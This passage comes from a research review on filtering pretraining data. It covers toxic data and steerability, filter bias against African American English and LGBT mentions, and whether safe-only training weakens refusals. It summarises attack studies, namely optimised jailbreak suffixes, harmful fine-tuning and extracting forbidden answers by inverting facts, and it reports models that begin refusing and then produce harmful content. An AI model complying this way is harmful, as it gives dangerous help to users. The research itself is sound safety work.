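Supervised fine-tuning gained little from the toxic data. With DPO, adding 10% 4chan data lowered toxicity by 11 points on ToxiGen and more than halved it on RealToxicityPrompts, while language loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. This is probably the most useful result for developers, since DPO is a common training method and fluency barely declined.

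Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose again above that, though it stayed below the level of the model trained without any. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%. The exact optimum means little, since each setting had only two models and the researchers chose 10% after seeing the results. They advise developers to find their own percentage by experiment.

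The proposed mechanism doesn't easily explain the reversal. Toxicity identification kept improving as the share of toxic training data rose to 25%, so the models apparently kept getting better at representing toxicity even as they became harder to steer away from it. A clear concept may be necessary for control, but other factors must matter too. Li and colleagues leave the question open, but one possibility is that a model trained on so much abuse has a stronger tendency to produce it, which steering then has to overcome.

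They also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding text optimised to make each model comply. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the model trained without 4chan data and 82% on the one trained with 10%. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. This is weak evidence that toxic data makes a model harder to attack, because the 15-request gap under strong steering could be chance, and the steering also damaged the 4chan model's fluency more.

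### How far the result applies

Adding 4chan posts to a corpus is different from leaving the web unfiltered. A filter such as the one in *Apertus* removes many kinds of pages from many sites, including some harmless pages. The 4chan posts came from a single board, "Politically Incorrect", and are much more uniformly hateful. A model may learn the concept of toxicity better from them than from the same number of flagged web pages, or it may learn a narrower version of it. The experiment therefore supports adding a measured amount of uniformly hateful text more directly than it supports abandoning filters.

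It also lacks a control that would show whether the abuse itself was responsible. The training sets that included 4chan had more text in total, and more of it was informal conversation, the same confound as in the HateBERT experiment.

Steering happens while the model runs, so if a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the steering out and get the more toxic model, which scores 49.5 instead of 41.4 on ToxiGen. They could also push the activations the other way, and a cleaner direction should make that easier, though the paper did not test it. DPO does change the weights, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers undid its protection by shifting the activations. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the steering on, so it has more to gain from toxic training data than one that publishes the weights.

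Scale is the largest uncertainty, because K2-Horizon's biggest model was trained on more than 500 times as much text as any of these models. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that models become steerable for different concepts at different points in pretraining. The OLMo model trained without 4chan may not have reached that point for toxicity, and might have done so with more ordinary web text. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, the loss caused by overlapping features falls in inverse proportion to a model's number of dimensions, so a large model should also have less interference to begin with.

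### Evidence from other experiments

Work on factual knowledge supports the link between frequency and clean directions. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. They counted how often the two names in each fact appeared together in the training data, and tested how well a simple linear rule could approximate the model's computation. The two measures were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). An accurate rule usually existed once the pairs had appeared together about 4,000 times on average for OLMo-1B, and about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo-7B, regardless of when in training this happened.

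If toxicity works the same way, a filter does harm only when it leaves fewer examples than some threshold. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 useful examples of a kind of insult and a filter removes 95% of them. The remaining 5,000 might still be enough, especially for a large model. But the comparison is loose, because toxicity depends on context rather than on two names appearing together, and Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, leaving everything else to future work.

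Independent evidence also links reading a concept from a model to steering it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found, across 24 families of concepts, that simple steering works when a linear method can read the concept from the model in a form that lines up with the model's output. If the model doesn't represent the concept yet, no steering method works. Even a concept with a clear direction can be hard to isolate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up whatever else those examples have in common.

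Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) partially replicated this result in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as Li and colleagues used. The training data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, rather than raw abuse. The earlier this material began to appear in training, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text. Exposure again produced a clearer concept, but apparently the text did not have to be as toxic as 4chan.

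In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, bias fell after researchers removed toxic sentences from the training data. They did not steer the models afterwards, so the result is consistent with Li and colleagues, who also found that a model trained on cleaner data behaves better if nobody intervenes after training.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the idea that a model must know a subject in order to handle it. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. Models trained without whole medical documents did worse than unfiltered models, as that idea predicts, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But models trained with only the individual medical words and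 phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the results on toxicity. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, so it only has to learn to refuse when those words appear. Toxic text consists mostly of words the model already knows from harmless contexts, so unfamiliarity is a much weaker signal. They tested this explanation by checking whether linear probes could distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Probes on the filtered models did poorly, although they could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models.

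A moderation model has to make this finer distinction when the same slur appears in a news report and in a comment on a stranger's photograph.

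## What filters do to minority groups

A filter meant to make a model safer has to distinguish abuse from text that only mentions it. Filters often get this wrong, and they make more mistakes with text by or about minorities, including groups the developer hoped to protect. They remove a larger share of this text, which can make the model less fair.

### Why identity looks like toxicity

A toxicity classifier usually receives only the text, not the author's race or religion. In that sense it satisfies fairness through unawareness, but the words often reveal who wrote the text or who it is about. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why classifiers treat such clues as signs of toxicity.

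The people who label the training data may misjudge speech they don't know. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar, in which "he running" can mean "he is running". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators called fewer of the dialect tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

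The second reason applies even if every label is right. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so the names of those groups are common in toxic comments. Suppose 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic, and the word "Muslim" occurs in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. The toxic share of comments containing the word is then

0.1 × 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 40%

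A classifier that relies on the word "Muslim" will start from a 40% chance that "I am a Muslim doctor" is toxic, compared with 10% for the average comment. The 40% estimate may be fair for angry comment threads, but it is far too high for the web as a whole, where the filter will be used.

Word lists also catch slurs that a group has reclaimed, meaning that its members use them among themselves to express pride or friendship.

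### What the C4 word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4, a filtered training dataset, with a version made without its word blocklist. The list, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed pages. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was the kind of material the list was meant to remove,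 but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage.

The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

These figures depend on a dialect model that works poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 C4 texts that the model had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the model's lowest-confidence texts but only 23% of its highest-confidence ones. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the 42% was probably spam or song lyrics,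 so the loss of ordinary Black speech could be larger or smaller than that figure.

The dialect is rare in C4 mainly because of the source web pages and the other cleaning steps, not the word list. According to Deas and colleagues, it made up 0.11% of documents before the word list was applied and 0.07% after.

### Training on what remains

Dodge and colleagues did not train any models. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that scored above a cut-off on Perspective. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. (Perspective scored just 0.6% of their C4 above 0.5, compared with 24% in the study by Longpre and colleagues, so the cut-offs in the two studies are not comparable.)

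The strictest filter made the models less toxic by the usual measure. When the models continued harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 44% to 17%.

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering the training data changed a model's ability to predict different kinds of text. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Filtering also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than White-aligned ones (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

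Human raters also found far fewer of the filtered model's high-scoring continuations toxic than their Perspective scores implied, and the mismatch grew as the detoxification got stronger. Of the continuations that still scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", so a developer who kept filtering until the scores reached zero might end up mostly removing harmless mentions of gay people. Perspective also rated the filtered model as more likely to produce toxic text after tweets in African American English than after White-aligned ones (22% against 14%), but human raters saw no clear difference.

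Welbl and colleagues also warn that a small rise in loss can hide a large bias. Suppose a company checks a model's output and blocks 99% of all texts that mention women. The probability of producing any such text falls at most a hundredfold. Spread over a text of n tokens, this raises the loss per token by no more than

ln(100) / n

For a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.046. Women would almost disappear from the output, but the average loss would barely change.

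### Other ways of detoxifying a model

Xu and colleagues found similar harm without filtering any pretraining data. They tested four ways to make GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, less toxic after pretraining. One trained it further on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic text during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among. With one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. For the dialect test, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American and White-aligned English, so differences in subject cannot explain the result. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American versions before steering,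 and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of the other steering method. That setting would make the model useless for anybody, but the gap also widened at milder settings.

Crowdworkers who compared continuations with those of the original GPT-2 also found that, with all four methods, the text was more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of the dialect would have to change how they write for such a model to work well for them.

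Like pretraining filters, all four methods rely on toxicity labels or on a classifier trained on them. They share a source of error in the labelled data, and the stage at which the developer uses that data matters less.

### Reweighting what the filter leaves

Filtering images can cause the same problem. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that this removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not break the company's rules. OpenAI deliberately set the classifiers to remove too much, reasoning that it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has already learned.

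OpenAI tested the filter by training two smaller models, one with it and one without. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. This may be because filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI thought that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

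It corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A second classifier looked at an image x and estimated whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. The weight was

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. This gave more weight to the kinds of image the filter had removed most often. OpenAI kept the classifier fairly weak, because a very accurate one would have learned to copy the filter. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

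Reweighting takes little work, and a developer could try it on text. If a filter removes 42% of the documents in a dialect, giving the rest a weight of 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7, would restore the dialect's share. However, reweighting can only increase the influence of documents that passed the filter. C4's filter removed every page containing a word on its blocklist, so no weight could bring back a page that reclaims a listed slur. Reweighting also leaves the bias of the original data in place. OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one.

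### Whether better classifiers solve the problem

Most of this evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, and filters may have improved since, but developers were already trying to replace word lists then. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model to find pages that a racist slogan would plausibly follow. Models trained on the remaining data beat models trained with a word list alone on two language benchmarks. But people who read a sample of what the method proposed to remove judged 9% harmful and 83% harmless. Another 6% discussed or opposed hateful views.

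Results from more recent comparisons are mixed. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on web pages that mention well-known people and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0 |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 4.2 |
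| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 1.2 |

All three classifiers removed far fewer mentions of women than the word list did, so the reply is right in absolute terms. But two of them were more lopsided than the word list. Perspective was nearly even, but it flagged very little at the high cut-off of 0.8 used here, and a developer who lowered the cut-off would remove more. Some of the gap also reflects what the pages contain, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor.

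The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues included three guardrails, which are recent language models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The percentages below are calculated only from sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, so they are useful only for comparing the columns.

| System | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
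| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The guardrails were about as uneven as the word list, flagging transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of the comparison group. The audit does not show how much of this difference is error, because the sentences about the two groups may differ in other ways. Two annotators said they would keep 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. This suggests that the filters remove many sentences they should keep, but the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed.

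Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and compared their answers with those of people from the communities concerned. No system agreed with these people reliably, and all did worst on slurs reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current model might do better. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found a similar weakness in five commercial moderation services. The services relied heavily on identity terms, flagging harmless text that contained words such as "Jews" or "Gays" and missing hatred that named no group.

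Better language understanding may not be enough, because whether a slur is an insult can depend on who is speaking, and that information is often missing from a web page. The family history in the cancer data posed the same problem. Sap's annotators became more accurate about dialect when they knew more about the speaker, and a filter may need the same kind of information.

### Models that fail to notice race

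Developers also discourage bias in post-training by teaching a model not to endorse stereotypes. Two studies suggest that this can make a model worse at noticing when race or another group difference matters. The studies concern post-training and prompts, not filtering, so they show only that a similar problem can arise without removing any data.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had post-trained as an assistant. Both had the same pretraining data. In some prompts, the researchers asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In others, they asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should reject the statements and pair the words at random, giving "black" the negative word half the time.

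| Llama 3 70B | Agrees with the stereotype | Pairs "black" with the bad word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After post-training | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the assistant interpreting "black" and "white" mainly as colours. In a smaller Llama 3 model they examined, the base version represented the words about equally as races and as colours, while the assistant represented them mainly as colours. They suggest that the assistant's training against racism therefore did not take effect. When the prompts instead used names that make race obvious, such as DeShawn and Jake, the large assistant gave the Black names the bad word only 38.5% of the time.

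The researchers tested the explanation by pushing the smaller assistant to treat the two words as races. Replacing its activations for the words with activations from a prompt about race cut the share of biased pairings from 97% to 71%. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples that used the words to mean races cut the share to 42% and also reduced its agreement with openly stated stereotypes.

This is good evidence that the safeguard depends on recognising the subject, but weaker evidence that post-training makes a model treat Black people worse. Revolvers are often black, and English has long associated the colour with bad things, so a model that interprets the words as colours may pair "black" with guns or negative words for reasons unrelated to race. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial.

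Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, looked at questions where the right answer does depend on the group. A synagogue in the United States may, for example, prefer Jewish candidates for a director who will set its policies, though most employers may not consider religion. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they should be treated alike. Two scores measure the result:

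- Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus all the cases in the second half where the model wrongly singles out a group.

A model that gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly singles out a group 200 times in the second set scores 0.6 and 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of 0, although it would look perfectly fair on most older tests. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded treating all groups the same.

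Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two such benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues suspect post-training is the cause, but they compared only finished models, so they could not isolate its effect. Half of their question sets rest on contestable values, such as whether employers should make extra efforts to hire under-represented groups.

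The factual questions avoid that objection, and instructions to be unbiased still made the models worse at most of them. Given such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences helped them recognise more real ones, but also led them to draw more distinctions between groups where there should have been none.

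## Why training only on safe data can leave a model less safe

Even a filter good enough to spare news reports and pages by gay writers may not make a model safer. In at least one experiment, a model trained only on harmless documents was slightly less safe than one trained on the whole web. Researchers have offered two opposing explanations. One is that the model learned too little about harmful requests to refuse them reliably. The other is that it still learned too much, because it can work out harmful answers from harmless text.

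### Training on the safest documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers to score web documents for harm from 0 to 5, and kept the higher score to let through as little unsafe text as possible. As a result, harmless documents also scored above 0. One model they tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

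They then pretrained one model with 1.7 billion parameters on all the documents and another on only those that scored 0. Both models went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned both on school mathematics problems, because earlier work had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. On standard sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 38.8% for the model pretrained on everything and 43.8% for the model pretrained only on documents that scored 0.

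Maini and colleagues attribute the rise to a lack of exposure, because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But the model had seen some, since its post-training data included harmful requests paired with refusals. Even a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with few harmful requests before it was trained on the mathematics problems. So the score-0 model's weakness is probably that its refusals don't last well.

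Refusals learned in post-training might not last if pretraining gave the model only a weak concept of harm. Post-training teaches a model to decline certain kinds of requests, but the model must already have some idea of what those kinds are. Without a clear idea, it may tie its refusals to the wording of the post-training examples, and a little unrelated training could then weaken them. This explanation is plausible and fits the 4chan experiment's finding that more exposure to toxic text gives a model a clearer concept of toxicity. The score-0 experiment did not look inside the models, though, so it doesn't test the mechanism.

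### Less text or less variety

The score-0 model's smaller training set probably does not explain why it was less safe. A serious shortage of text should make a model worse at many things, but the score-0 model averaged 42.7% across nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on everything. It did slightly better on science exam questions and slightly worse on everyday physical reasoning.

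Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Maini's, provide a second check. Straight after pretraining, their model trained only on safe text was less safe than those also trained on harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the amount can't account for the difference. However, the team didn't train a model on the raw web, so their result doesn't show that safe text alone is worse than no filtering.

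Lost variety is harder to rule out as a cause. A scorer could mark a document as risky for reasons ranging from financial advice to terrorism, and one page that Maini and colleagues chose to rewrite was about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A model trained only on score-0 text misses much of what people write about crime, war and racism. It might refuse badly because it knows little about these subjects, even if it has a good general idea of harm.

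The evidence on whether safe-only training leaves a model knowing fewer facts is inconsistent. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the safe-only model of Sam and colleagues got 6.0% right, against 12.7% for the model that saw rewritten harmful material from the start, which looks like a loss of facts. But in the earlier study the score-0 model got 34.6%, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 35.2%, and adding rewritten material lowered the score slightly. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to train another model with an equal amount of harmless text on the same subjects removed.

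Another result supports the idea that safe-only models have a poor concept of harm. Sam and colleagues also sent their models ordinary, harmless requests. The earlier the rewritten material appeared in a model's training, the fewer of these requests the model refused. A model that is merely too permissive would refuse fewer requests of every kind, but one that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones will answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

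### How much weight five points can bear

The gap between 38.8% and 43.8% is small for a comparison between two pretrained models. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that added 4chan posts to a training corpus, describes a similar test on models of the same size. It reports a spread of about 1 to 3 points between runs after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Repeating the pretraining would probably add more variation.

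Attack success rates also depend on how success is judged. For one model under one attack, Li and colleagues found a rate of 86% when they counted every answer that was not recognisably a refusal, and 19% when they had another language model judge whether the answer complied. Small models often ramble without refusing or complying. Comparing rates between studies is therefore risky, and even within a study a change of a few points may reflect how the models ramble.

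*Deep Ignorance* retested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained with toxic and harmful text filtered out and one trained without that filtering. It tested each model with 250 harmful requests and several kinds of attack, both with and without extra defences. The two models had similar general ability. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant when an attacker fine-tuned it to be harmful, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of attack made through the prompt. Two other kinds of attack had little success against either model.

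The retest only partly replicates the original test. The filtered model did a little worse in the original, which used harmless fine-tuning, but a little better in the retest, which used harmful fine-tuning. Based on both tests, removing generally harmful text does not reliably protect a model. Whether it makes a model less safe overall is much less certain and seems to depend on the attack.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that removing content has so little effect here, unlike with biological knowledge, because a model needs hardly any precise facts to insult someone or try to answer a harmful request. The judge in the retest graded each answer on both how far the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded, so a model can score for trying while knowing very little.

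### Working the answer out from safe text

Even a perfect filter might leave a model able to do harm. To study this, Li and colleagues invented a small medical world in which they knew exactly which statements were harmful. It contains 10,000 made-up drugs, with names such as glynervoxil, and 1,500 outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. Training sentences link drugs and outcomes in either direction.

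| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A leads to lower blood pressure | Drug B leads to heart failure |
| From outcome to drug | Lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A | Heart failure can be caused by drug B |

Only the statement at the bottom right counts as harmful, because it answers someone looking for a way to cause heart failure. The statement above it contains the same fact, but Li and colleagues allow it. A patient may ask whether drug B is safe, and the model needs this information before it recommends a drug itself. The added risk is also low, because anyone can look up a drug's side effects with a search engine.

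The trouble is that both sentences describe the same pair. Write R for the set of all true pairs (a, c) in which drug a causes outcome c. A forward question asks for

F(a) = {c : (a, c) is in R}

and a reverse question asks for

G(c) = {a : (a, c) is in R}.

Anyone who knows F for every drug can work out G for any outcome by going through the list. Deleting the reverse statements about unsafe outcomes still leaves every drug-outcome pair in the data, because the forward statements contain them all. A lender who deletes the race column has a similar problem, since other columns can serve as proxies for race, although a proxy usually gives only a good guess and a forward statement gives the answer.

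A language model doesn't go through a list, so it was not obvious that it could make the inversion. Li and colleagues tested this by pretraining 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the data. In post-training, they taught the models to answer questions about the drugs but refuse when asked what would cause an unsafe outcome. They then attacked the models and counted an attack as successful if the model named a correct drug.

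| Removed before pretraining | Success of an attack during use | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse statements about unsafe outcomes | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| All statements about unsafe outcomes | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The model in the first row was not trained on any sentences of the forbidden kind, and luck can't explain its answers. The world has 20,000 links, each between one drug and one outcome. That gives each outcome about 13 causes among the 10,000 drugs, so a random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time.

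The model probably combined two things it had learned from the data left in training. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" supplied the facts, and the reverse statements about safe outcomes gave it practice in going from an outcome back to a drug. Removing those reverse statements as well would be a useful test of whether the ability depends on them, but doctors could then no longer ask the model what lowers blood pressure.

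In a harder version of the world, each drug causes a change in the body and two such changes together produce an outcome, so a model has to reason through an intermediate step. A model pretrained without safety reflections still gave the forbidden answer 64.2% of the time under one attack, but only 2.2% under another. A low success rate on one attack is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to work out the answer.

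### What it costs to remove everything

Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome stopped the attacks, but general accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, which Li and colleagues describe as severe harm to the model's usefulness.

Part of the drop may come from how accuracy was measured. The test covers three kinds of question, one of which asks what a drug does when the right answer is an unsafe outcome. A model that has never read about unsafe outcomes can't answer those questions. If the three kinds counted equally and the model had been equally good at all of them, getting every question of that kind wrong would lower its accuracy to 49.0%, even if it did as well as before on the rest. The actual figure was higher, so the experiment gives no evidence that the filter damaged the model's knowledge of safe outcomes.

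The loss is still real, because the model can no longer answer the questions a careful patient would ask. If it can't say that drug B causes heart failure, it may recommend the drug. Toxicity filters have a similar problem, but in the medical case the dangerous and protective uses depend on the same fact, so even a perfectly accurate filter can't remove one and keep the other.

Filtering is likely to work better in practice than it did in this experiment. The researchers restated each link in as many as 1,400 wordings, whereas a dangerous fact on the web may appear in only a few technical papers. Inverting a table of side effects also takes very few steps, while working out a long laboratory procedure from general textbooks takes many more, any of which could go wrong.

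The medical world also helps interpret the score-0 result. Safe text may contain most of what harmful answers require, which can explain why a model trained only on safe text complies with harmful requests at all. But a model trained on everything has the same safe facts and the unsafe ones too, so this can't explain why the filtered model would comply more often. If the five-point rise is real, it needs the other explanation, which is that the filtered model is worse at recognizing what to refuse.

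### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of leftover ability in image generators trained on real data. In *No Safe Dose*, they trained one text-to-image model repeatedly, changing the share of unsafe images in a collection of about 8 million. A classifier identified the unsafe images, using categories such as violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to draw out unsafe images.

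| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures, ordinary prompts | Unsafe pictures, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Removing the 96,000 flagged images from the original collection lowered the unsafe share of the output across all prompts from 20.6% to 16.6%, with no measurable effect on picture quality. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The unsafe share rose to 26.2% when the same 96,000 images were in a collection of only 1 million.

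But a model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for nearly one in five hostile prompts. To test whether the filter had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged and trained again. This lowered the overall rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The computer-generated images in their collection weren't the cause either, because the rate rose to 23.1% when they used about 1.5 million real web images filtered by the original classifier.

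They conclude that the model composes unsafe pictures from safe parts. A model trained on pictures of a man asleep on a floor and of spilled red paint may be able to combine them into a murder scene. The differences between categories fit this reasonably well. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose steadily with the amount in the training data, since a model needs examples of naked bodies to learn what they look like. Hate and self-harm showed no such trend. Whether a picture is hateful often depends on how ordinary things are combined, and a filter that judges one image at a time can't remove every image of those things.

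The case for composition depends on ruling out other causes, and the text encoder has been only partly ruled out. This separate network processes the model's prompts and was trained beforehand on other data that the image filter never touched. Replacing it with an encoder designed for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the unsafe ability evidently depended on the original encoder. Removing a single "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's output made no difference, which the researchers take as evidence that the rest of the ability lies in the image generator, but an encoder could represent unsafe content in more than one direction.

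Fine-tuning reduced safety here too. After further training on a small collection of attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe, the cleanest model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, which was still the lowest. The rates for the models trained on unsafe images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points.

That ordering differs from the one in *Safety Pretraining*, where the filtered language model ended up less safe than the unfiltered one. A likely reason is that the image models didn't refuse requests. They drew whatever the prompt described as well as they could, so a poor understanding of harm didn't make them less safe. A chatbot has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it, so filtering can make it worse at refusing.

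### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

Recognizing a harmful request may be necessary for refusing it, but it is not enough. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three coding models before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples largely stopped them from refusing. The fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98.5% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test.

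In the later layers of all three models, linear probes fitted to the activations at the end of a request separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97. The results were almost the same before and after the harmful fine-tuning, so the models still contained the information that a request was harmful while they carried it out.

Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of each model, and they caution that a new probe can find information that the model no longer uses or that has moved to a different direction. It may also pick up the vocabulary of the requests rather than any judgement about them. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning left the distinction readable, but not that it left the model's original safety mechanism intact.

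A second experiment examined what one of the models did after it started to refuse. For 32 of 110 harmful requests, the model gave at least a 90% probability to opening with a refusal. In 22 of those 32 cases, it began by refusing and then wrote the harmful content.

These models had read ordinary web text without a strict safety filter, so there was no reason to doubt that they could recognise harm. The study therefore doesn't contradict the idea that filtering weakens recognition, but it does make it harder to infer poor recognition from poor refusals in the score-0 experiment. The mathematics problems might have damaged the model's concept of harm, or only the link between that concept and refusal. Fitting the same kind of probe to the score-0 and unfiltered models, before and after the mathematics training, would help to tell which. If harmful requests remained just as easy to detect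 in both models, the extra compliance would need a cause other than a failure to recognise harm.

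## When ignorance does make a model safer

A developer who relies on refusals needs the model to recognise a harmful request, decline it, and keep declining after further training. Removing dangerous knowledge avoids much of that difficulty, because a model's willingness to explain how to make a virus spread more easily matters much less if it doesn't know how. The strongest experiments on this kind of filtering have succeeded, using the same kinds of word lists and classifiers that gave disappointing results with toxic text.

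### Removing the biology behind biological weapons

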